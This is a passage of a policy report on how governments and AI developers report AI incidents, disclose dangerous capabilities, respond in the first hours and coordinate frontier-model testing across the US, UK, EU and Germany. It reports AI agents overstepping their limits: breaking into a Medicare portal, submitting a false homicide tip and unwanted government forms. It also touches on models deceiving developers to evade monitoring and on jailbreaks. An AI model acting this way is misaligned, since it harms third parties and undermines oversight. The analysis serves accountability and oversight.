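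Under the two state laws, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody died or was injured. The EU code would give it five days to report. Late changes to SB 53 narrowed the types of incident that employees can report with legal protection, according to *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* (San Francisco Public Press). Three of the four types now cover only incidents that have already injured or killed someone.

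All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. New York reduces this problem slightly by starting the deadline when the company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. This doesn't help when a company never reads its logs, because it then has no such belief.

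SB 53's periodic summaries could reveal a problem before it causes an incident. Every three months, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Only staff who need the information may read it. California lets the developer choose another reasonable interval, whereas New York's office must agree to the change. Because neither law prescribes the summary's contents, a company could comply with a few reassuring paragraphs.

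The public will learn little from either kind of report. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. State lawmakers and the governor may see them, though perhaps without details that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary to the legislature, which will not name companies, is due on January 1, 2027.

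### Applying the rules to Medicare and Philadelphia

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but it almost certainly did not require a report. The law's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which describes the agent's conduct well, but only if the harm involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The one reporting trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and there is no public evidence that the agent did this. The RAISE Act uses the same definition and was not yet in force.

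The EU code fits better, because a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes cyberattacks. The code also covers a model's whole life cycle, including versions with few or no safeguards, so internal use of a model sold in Europe could count. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. But the victim was Australian, and OpenAI could argue that reading some program files was not "serious". A European regulator could reasonably have asked for a report, though it is unclear whether it could have required one.

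Suppose all three sets of rules had applied, and OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12. New York would have required a report by August 15, the EU by August 17 and California by August 27. OpenAI sent its email on September 10, two weeks after the last of these deadlines.

Even a report filed on time would have gone to government officials rather than to the owner of the hacked system. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but it does not require anyone to tell the owner. New York's office may forward reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The EU code asks companies to identify the victim in their report but sets no deadline for contacting the victim.

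The Philadelphia case was less serious. On July 18, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On a police website about unsolved murders, the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event.

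The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). None of the three sets of rules would have required a report. Nobody suffered physical harm, and filling out a public form is not a cybersecurity breach. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the two states' computing threshold. The incident was at most a near miss, since a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The EU code calls for reporting patterns of near misses only when a company is already reporting a connected serious incident.

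Lawmakers wrote these rules for disasters, so the rules don't cover the incidents that developers are having now. A second trigger could require a developer to contact the owner of the affected system within a day of confirming that its model had got past an access control, taken non-public data, or submitted false information to an outside organization. The coordination body could receive a copy of the notice within three days. The trigger should exclude trivial cases, because agents visit so many websites that a small agency could not read a notice about each one.

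### The Super Intelligence Force's demand and the Treasury's clearinghouse

In October 2026, the leaders of the White House's new AI task force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice, weak repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". According to Stan, the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. This may be the incident that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, in which a model sent forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

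The demand covers far more than the state laws do. Emil Michael is to build a reporting system at the Pentagon to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. That could have covered the Medicare breach, but it also covers minor jailbreaks, such as getting a chatbot to swear. The public account gives no deadline, definition of an incident or penalty. After what happened to Anthropic in June, companies will take the threat seriously. But because the threat is vague, it may lead them to report either everything or only what their lawyers have approved.

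Congress has considered a more orderly channel. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. That would make it harder for an administration to withhold a report from Congress.

The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 placed under the Treasury instead handles flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. Models are finding these flaws faster than people can fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and more than 99 percent of those Anthropic had discovered were still unpatched. These figures come from a letter that 35 House members from both parties sent to the National Cyber Director in May, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026).

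The letter explains what such a clearinghouse would have to do. Suppose three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use. Someone has to check that the flaw is real, notice that the three reports describe one problem, and rank it against thousands of others. The program's maintainers then need time to write a fix while the attack code stays secret. If hospitals can't install the fix quickly, they need advice on protecting themselves in the meantime.

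The lawmakers wanted CISA to lead this work, since it already coordinates software repairs. Three weeks later, the president put the Treasury in charge. The Treasury knows the banks well, but hospitals and water utilities may find it an odd agency to call. Companies will also want to know whether the NSA can use a reported flaw for spying before anyone fixes it. The letter asked whether the government's procedure for such decisions can handle so many new flaws.

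In the Medicare case, the clearinghouse could have shared information about the flaw in the portal, but it would not have been the right body to ask why an AI agent had exploited that flaw or whether OpenAI had stopped other agents from doing the same.

### Reporting a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it

A developer may also discover, before any incident occurs, that its model can do something dangerous. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a procedure for reporting dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both good and harmful purposes. They adapted the way security researchers report software flaws, often through a coordinator who keeps the details private until a fix is ready.

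Take a model that can redesign a toxin so that companies selling made-to-order DNA no longer recognize it. Under the proposal, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. A finder reports the capability. This may be the developer, an outside tester or an academic.
2. A coordinator inside the government checks the evidence and judges how urgent it is.
3. The coordinator alerts defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. Here they would include health officials and the DNA companies.
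4. The defenders improve their screening and tell the coordinator what else they need to know.
5. Other developers test their own models for the same skill, and the finder publishes what is safe to publish.

With the central coordinator, the finder does not have to work out which of a dozen agencies employs the right expert. The coordinator can also connect reports that look harmless separately, such as similar results from two rival companies that would otherwise not know about each other's results.

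A similar case began in 2023, when Microsoft researchers discovered that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from DNA screening software. They quietly worked with the screening companies, which improved their software over about ten months. Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 and kept the most sensitive data behind an access procedure. The improved software still missed about 3 percent of the disguised proteins most likely to work.

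The researchers had to find the right people themselves. Their case was fairly easy because a small industry could fix most of the problem. Usually a capability has no equivalent of a software patch. If a model becomes very good at persuading people to hand over their passwords, millions of organizations may need to defend themselves, and the coordinator can't brief them all in secret. It may have to ask the developer to delay the release or publish a general warning.

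Later proposals have extended the idea to ordinary faults in AI systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside researchers who test in good faith, and a shared way to send reports to every affected company. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In their 2026 letter, the House members asked for rules on which findings officials can publish, which should go only to vetted defenders, and which need a restricted government channel.

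CAISI is the natural coordinator in the United States, because it is already industry's official point of contact and can check whether a claimed capability is real. It would need people on duty around the clock and the right to call experts in other departments directly. With its present staff, it could probably handle a few urgent reports a year.

### A sharing center run by its members

Companies can also warn each other without going through the government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations. Participants ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell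 AI security services and could profit from several of the recommendations, but they did not list a center for sharing information among those closely tied to their business.

The agenda calls for "dedicated, trusted systems" that connect AI companies, other industries and government. The usual model is an information sharing and analysis center. American banks founded one in 1999, and other industries have followed. Members pay for a small staff that receives reports at any hour, removes the reporting company's name on request, and sends out a warning. A color label on each message shows who may see it: red for the named recipients only, amber for the members' own organizations and customers, and green for the wider industry.

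Suppose a developer discovers one morning that thieves are using stolen passwords to copy its model's answers on a huge scale. The developer sends the center the thieves' internet addresses and the pattern of their questions. By the afternoon, four other developers have searched their own records, and one has found the same thieves. None of this requires a government agency to decide whether the event meets a legal definition.

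The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already allows some of this exchange, but a company can benefit from everyone else's warnings without sending any. A center could require members to report certain events, such as attempts to steal model weights, and suspend members that don't. It should also admit smaller developers, cloud companies and testing institutes, since their systems may be easier targets.

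Companies take legal risks when they share information with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written to protect them from legal claims, including some antitrust claims, when they exchange information about threats to computer systems. The act probably wouldn't cover a warning that a model gives good advice about biological viruses. The House members asked whether Congress should extend such protection to the sharing of sensitive findings about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

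A member-run center suits attacks from outside, because any member could be a victim and none is to blame. It is less suited to a company's own failures. OpenAI would have had little commercial reason to tell its rivals about the Medicare breach before it told Australia, and the center could not have told Australia without permission.

### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

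The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were wary, because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. So the agency asked NASA, which had aviation experts but no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's system opened in April 1976 and has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude fills out a form and sends it to NASA. Analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the pilot's name and other identifying details, and return the date-stamped part of the form that shows who sent it. If several pilots describe the same confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA. NASA also publishes anonymized reports in a database and a newsletter.

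The date stamp lets the pilot prove when the report was sent. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the pilot has had no other finding of a violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. Pilots give up very little by reporting and gain some protection, which is probably the main reason NASA receives so many reports.

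Nobody can use the system's reports to measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary. Its anonymity would also be hard to reproduce with only half a dozen frontier developers. A report that mentioned the company had reviewed "billions" of agent runs to find the incident could have come from two or three companies at most, so the recipient would have to remove technical details that make the report useful.

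NASA's reporting system for pilots protects an individual who made a mistake, while state AI laws put the duty to report on the company. A similar system for AI could accept reports from individual engineers, who often see a problem long before their managers decide how to classify it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53's whistleblower protection excludes most people who work for AI companies, so many engineers now have no safe place to send such a report.

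The Pentagon's planned system is nearly the opposite of NASA's, because the department buys AI models and is fighting one of their developers in court. A better recipient for incident reports would have technical staff, no contracts with developers and no power to punish them. The nonprofit MITRE, which already runs an exchange of airline safety data, or a protected unit within NIST might be suitable. The unit would send anonymized lessons from the reports to CAISI and the other developers.

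Immunity should be narrower for AI companies than for pilots. A company that reports an accidental breach within a few days could avoid a government fine for the breach itself, but not for hiding it or ignoring an earlier warning. It would also have to tell the victim, who could still sue. Otherwise a large company might use a report to settle a serious case cheaply.

### Who may act in the first hours

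Suppose that at 7 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer notices that an internal agent has entered a hospital network and is copying files. No American law names one official who takes charge of such an emergency. Several organizations could act that evening, each with different powers:

| Who | What they can do at once | Authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop the agent, cancel its passwords, restrict related models | Control of its own systems | Can't recall copies that have left its servers |
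| The hospital | Disconnect the network and save the logs | Ownership | Has to know about the attack |
| CISA | Help the hospital and warn others; its parent department can order civilian federal agencies to protect themselves | Federal cybersecurity law | Can't order the developer to do anything |
| FBI | Investigate, and seize or search computers with a warrant | Criminal law and a judge's order | Needs evidence of a crime |
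| Commerce Department | Require a license for foreign access to the model | Export-control law | Aimed at exports, and open to challenge in court |
| CAISI | Help find the cause and test the repair | Its agreements with developers | Can only advise |

The developer and the hospital can do the most in the first hour, so the engineer should stop the agent and call the hospital before anyone writes a report. The engineer needs standing permission to do this. If stopping an expensive training run requires a vice president's approval, the agent may keep running until the vice president can be reached.

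Criminal law fits this emergency poorly because federal hacking law generally requires intent, and the developer may have had none. The FBI could still investigate whether an outsider had manipulated the agent, and it has intervened remotely before. In 2021, a judge let it delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft email servers without asking the owners first, but it did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. The House members asked whether the government has enough authority to act when an attack is imminent, owners can't install repairs normally, and "involuntary patching may be necessary".

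The largest gap is what happens if the developer refuses to stop. It might argue that the hospital is mistaken, or that shutting down the model would harm thousands of other customers. The Commerce Department's action in June 2026 took effect within hours, but it relied on a disputed reading of export law and cut off customers who had nothing to do with the problem. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act as a way to force companies into the government's testing scheme, but nobody has tested whether it would let the president switch off a model.

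ARI's proposed emergency order would give the government a clearer power, and would expire after 72 hours unless officials went to court. The order should apply only to the agent or model involved, and the official who signs it should write down the evidence the same day. That official should belong to a civilian agency and be able to call on the NSA or the FBI, because the first decision is usually a technical one about what to turn off.

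In January 2025, CISA published a guide to voluntary sharing of AI security information. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked response plans third for cost-effectiveness among the measures they considered, and the House members wanted plans for stolen weights, unauthorized access to restricted models and foreign models with similar hacking skills. A useful plan would name a duty officer and a deputy at each developer and agency, and state what each person may do without asking anyone. The coordination body could test the plan twice a year by calling those people at night with an invented incident and timing how long they take to reach the victim.

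## Working with more than one government

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running inside an American company, and the Australian government learned about it from an email. Most governments depend on foreign companies for this kind of information, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain, the European Union and Germany have each set up a body to learn about frontier models for themselves. These bodies sit in different parts of government and have very different powers.

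| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Germany's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Government decision, November 2023 | Commission decision, January 2024 | National Security Council decision, June 8, 2026 |
| Home | Cabinet Office | European Commission | Two civilian agencies, for now |
| Main work | Tests and research | Enforcing the AI Act | Advising the government |
| Power over developers | None | Documents, access, changes to a model, fines | None so far |

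### Britain's institute and its lack of legal powers

In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). UK AISI is now closer to the prime minister, but it shares a department with officials who want the civil service to use more AI and would presumably welcome good test results. This conflict of interest is milder than that of the Pentagon, which is fighting a supplier in court.

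The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and more than £15 million for research grants. Some of its other staff come from the national security community, and its advisory board includes national security experts, so it can draw on the intelligence agencies without belonging to one.

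By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. More recently, it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that loses access to closed models can therefore study similar skills in an open-weight model about half a year later, although attackers can use that model too.

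Legally, the institute is just part of a ministry. Burnham could move it, and a successor could close it, without a vote in Parliament. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no legal right to test models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

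The British government is unconvinced that the law should require independent tests. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds argued on television on December 6 that such a law could cut the country off from technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His concern is reasonable, because a developer could launch elsewhere if Britain's demands conflicted with Washington's. But a law might help a developer that wants to cooperate, since the developer could tell American officials that it can't sell in Britain without a test. Neither argument applies to a model that only American organizations may use, because a law tied to British sales would not entitle the institute to see it.

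The institute has some freedom to speak publicly. On November 30 it published on its website a letter by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). CAISI's staff would find it hard to publish such a warning while White House officials limit what the center may release.

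### What the EU AI Office can demand

By contrast, Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand the technical documents a provider has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can require access through the provider's API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

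By early December 2026 the Office had held these powers for four months. Outsiders can't easily count how often it has used them, because the act doesn't require the Commission to announce each request for documents. A fine would be easier to see, but would normally come only after a long procedure. The act as passed in 2024 also gives providers until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into line.

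RUSI contrasts these powers with Executive Order 14409. Both give a government access to models, but the European rules are in a published law, while the American threshold is secret. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it, so a company and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether an ordinary account is enough.

A developer can also postpone the Office's strictest scrutiny by launching in the United States first, because the Office's powers concern models on the European market. Providers must notify the Office about very large models, so it knows when one is coming, but the notice involves no testing, and companies are reluctant to volunteer early access to a regulator.

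### Germany's unfinished institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to create an AI security institute, and by early August a first version was operating. Civilian agencies run it. LawAI (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual" institution with its core in two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety.

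The institute is meant to give the government technical expertise and help it assess strategic risks. It may exchange findings with foreign institutes and the EU AI Office, and has already started to. Its wider mandate is unsettled. The council's decision seems to mainly concern how advanced models affect cybersecurity, but several German proposals would add chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI. LawAI would also include specialized models, such as those trained on genomes, that could help someone design a pathogen.

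The institute can't compel developers, but its two host agencies have enforcement powers. BNetzA is now central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany. If a developer voluntarily showed the institute a weakness, BNetzA could in theory ask the Commission to act against the company. LawAI therefore suggests that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer. This would reassure companies, but it would be hard to arrange while the institute's staff work inside those agencies.

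LawAI would prefer the institute to be a limited company owned entirely by the German federal government. Germany already funds risky inventions through such a company, SPRIND, which a special law allows to pay some staff more than comparable civil servants and to carry over part of its money from one year to the next. As sole owner, the government could still appoint the director and issue instructions. A state-owned company would solve much of the pay problem that makes a private self-regulatory organization attractive in the United States, without giving industry seats on the board. But it would protect the institute less well than a private organization would from ministers who dislike its findings. Proposals for the institute's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the budget of Britain's institute.

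Germany has reason not to leave coordination with AI developers entirely to the EU AI Office, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and the Office looks at risks to the EU as a whole. A model that was unusually good at breaking into a German-made industrial controller might worry the German government long before it counted as an EU-wide risk.

### The international network

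In May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to connect their institutes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists them as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU's AI Office. When the network first met that November, Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy were not among the founding members.

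In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and try to agree on how to measure what models can do. Membership doesn't give an institute the right to see an unreleased model, and the network can't settle a dispute between two governments that both want to test one.

The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes shows why its technical work is useful. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. They did not need to negotiate access because the model's weights were public.

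### The American request of September 2026

Allies learned in September 2026 that they could quickly lose access to closed models. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) relays Politico's report of the request in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

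Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, said that only American organizations could use the model. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Anthropic also said it was working with the government to include more foreign partners. The institute had no legal right to object, so British officials could only complain to Washington.

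On October 11, less than three weeks later, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, repeated the report but had no immediate response from President Trump's representatives or the two companies. If the *Telegraph* was right, Britain regained access without knowing what rule had blocked it or whether that rule would apply to the next model.

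The American request was reasonable because if a new model can find flaws in the software that US agencies use, every additional copy or user increases the risk of a leak. But British agencies use much of the same software. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, The Straits Times reported. If attackers have a similar model, a delay that gives American defenders time to repair their systems leaves British systems exposed for longer.

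### Does the American framework bar sharing with foreign governments?

The White House has not published its testing framework, so nobody outside a small group of officials and companies can answer this question with confidence. Two days after the *Telegraph*'s report, Conner still listed it among the open questions.

If a foreign institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the executive order puts Washington first in the sequence but doesn't ban sharing models with that institute. Sending a model to London early wouldn't break Section 3 either, because the scheme is voluntary.

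The framework could add a condition for companies that join, such as a promise to wait for the government's approval before giving a model to anyone abroad. Such a condition would fit the official's claim that the September request reflected a standing policy. It would fit less well with the reported reversal, unless officials can waive it. Or the framework may not cover allies, in which case the cyber office was making its own policy.

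A legally binding ban would have to come from elsewhere, most likely export controls. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, which on its face included British government testers. So even a company that is sure the framework allows sharing has to consider whether the department might issue another such order. The government could remove most of this doubt, without revealing anything about the classified test, by publishing one sentence on whether and when allied institutes may test a model.

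### A model due in London while Washington decides

Suppose an American company plans to launch a model on day 60. UK AISI has reserved three weeks for it, starting on day 10. On day 1 the company asks the NSA whether the American scheme covers the model. By day 10 the NSA hasn't replied.

If the company makes the British government wait, the outcome depends on when the NSA answers and what it decides. The table assumes that the American government uses its full 30 days.

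| The NSA's answer | American test under the order | London's time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20: not covered | None | The full three weeks, starting ten days late |
| Day 20: covered | Days 20–50 | Ten days |
| Day 35: covered | Days 35–65 | None, unless the company postpones the launch |

Ten days might be enough for automated tests and a short report, but it would leave little time for specialists to attack the safeguards and none for the company to fix any flaws they found. If London had started on day 10 as planned, it would have finished around day 31, with four weeks left for repairs.

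On day 10 the company can't find a published rule that requires it to wait. A cautious lawyer will still advise against sending the model, because the company has much more to lose from angering the Commerce Department than from disappointing a British institute with no legal powers. The company should at least ask the NSA, CAISI and the Commerce Department for a written answer, and tell the institute that it has asked. Otherwise, the institute can't tell whether the company is obeying a request or using one as an excuse.

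Some work can continue in the meantime. British testers can check their software on the company's latest public model. They could also send some of their tests to CAISI, whose staff would run them on the new model and return the scores. But the British government may not want to share its most sensitive test questions, and CAISI has few people to spare. Letting British testers use the new model through the company's American servers probably wouldn't help, because in June the Commerce Department treated remote access by foreigners as an export.

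A better rule would give the United States a short, fixed head start. An allied institute could begin seven days after the company's question unless a named official objected in writing, gave a reason and set an end date. Britain's booking on day 10 would then normally stand. If the NSA found on day 5 that the model could break into a widely used program, it could ask for another week and warn British defenders about the flaw through existing intelligence channels. The United States would have to trust the British institute's security, so Britain could let American specialists inspect it.

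### Duplicated tests and incompatible secrets

Even when every government agrees to share access, the company has to explain the same system several times, set up separate accounts and answer questions from several teams during the busiest weeks before a launch. Much of the first round of testing is wasteful, since three institutes don't each need to confirm that a model can answer standard chemistry questions.

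A second team testing a model's safeguards may think of an attack that the first did not. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards after government testers in two countries had already attacked them. A second set of capability tests can also correct the first, as the less favorable British results for OpenAI's o1 did in 2024.

Secrecy is harder to coordinate than testing time. CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office may all want to understand the same weakness in a safeguard. If CAISI's finding includes classified information, CAISI could share it with a British tester who has the right clearance, because the US and UK have shared intelligence closely since the Second World War. Sharing it with the EU AI Office would be much harder. UK AISI may also have promised the company confidentiality. If so, it can't simply forward its own report to the EU AI Office.

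When UK AISI gives a developer a report under a voluntary agreement, the EU AI Office can demand that report from the developer. Findings from voluntary cooperation in the UK could therefore become evidence against the developer in the EU. Some companies may respond by asking UK AISI to deliver unfavorable findings by phone rather than in writing. The agreement with UK AISI can't override EU law, but the Commission could promise to request such reports only when it can't get the facts another way. This would be less convenient for the Commission, but it would make UK AISI's findings more likely to be written down.

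### Joint teams, mutual recognition and a shared summary

Joint teams are the most proven remedy, and CAISI and UK AISI have already used them for both American and Chinese models. The company deals with one team and one timetable, and each government sees the raw results and can question the other's methods. But a joint team can't work on a model that one government has withheld from the other. Open-weight models avoid this problem, so they are a good way for newer institutes, such as Germany's, to gain experience before a company trusts them with a secret model.

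Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's test instead of repeating it. Governments do this cautiously in other industries. Since 2014, members of the main international arrangement for certifying secure computer products have generally recognized each other's certificates only at the lower levels of scrutiny, unless they have agreed on shared requirements for the product. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they first spent years examining each other's inspectors.

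AI institutes could likewise begin by recognizing each other's automated tests. If UK AISI had run an agreed set of biology questions on the final version of a model, CAISI could repeat a tenth of them and accept the other results if the scores matched. Recognition should lapse when the company trains the model further. Each government should still decide for itself whether a risk is acceptable, because governments protect different systems and have different laws. The EU AI Office couldn't hand over its legal duties, though it might appoint a foreign or national institute's staff as independent experts. Institutes that want developers' trust may refuse such appointments, for the reason LawAI gives about BNetzA.

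Belfield proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonize national regimes and check that they work. Countries without a certified regime would lose the right to import the most advanced AI chips. This would give importing countries a strong reason to take part. The United States would have far less reason, because it controls much of the chip supply and would have to let outsiders judge its own regime. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. Britain and the United States could agree on testing dates sooner, without waiting for a treaty.

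A shared summary format is the easiest of these measures, and governments could adopt it without changing any law. Two pages would be enough to record the exact version of the model, the testers' level of access, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the main results with their uncertainty, and any faults the company had fixed. The form should also list the subjects that nobody tested, so that readers in other governments don't mistake a missing biology result for a reassuring one.

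Intelligence agencies often put the part of a report that allies may read below a marked line, and CAISI could do the same. The NSA's method would stay above the line. British and German officials would learn from the part below it that the model can break into a certain class of equipment, and when they may warn the owners. Writing the shared part first would keep a dispute over the secret part from delaying the warning.
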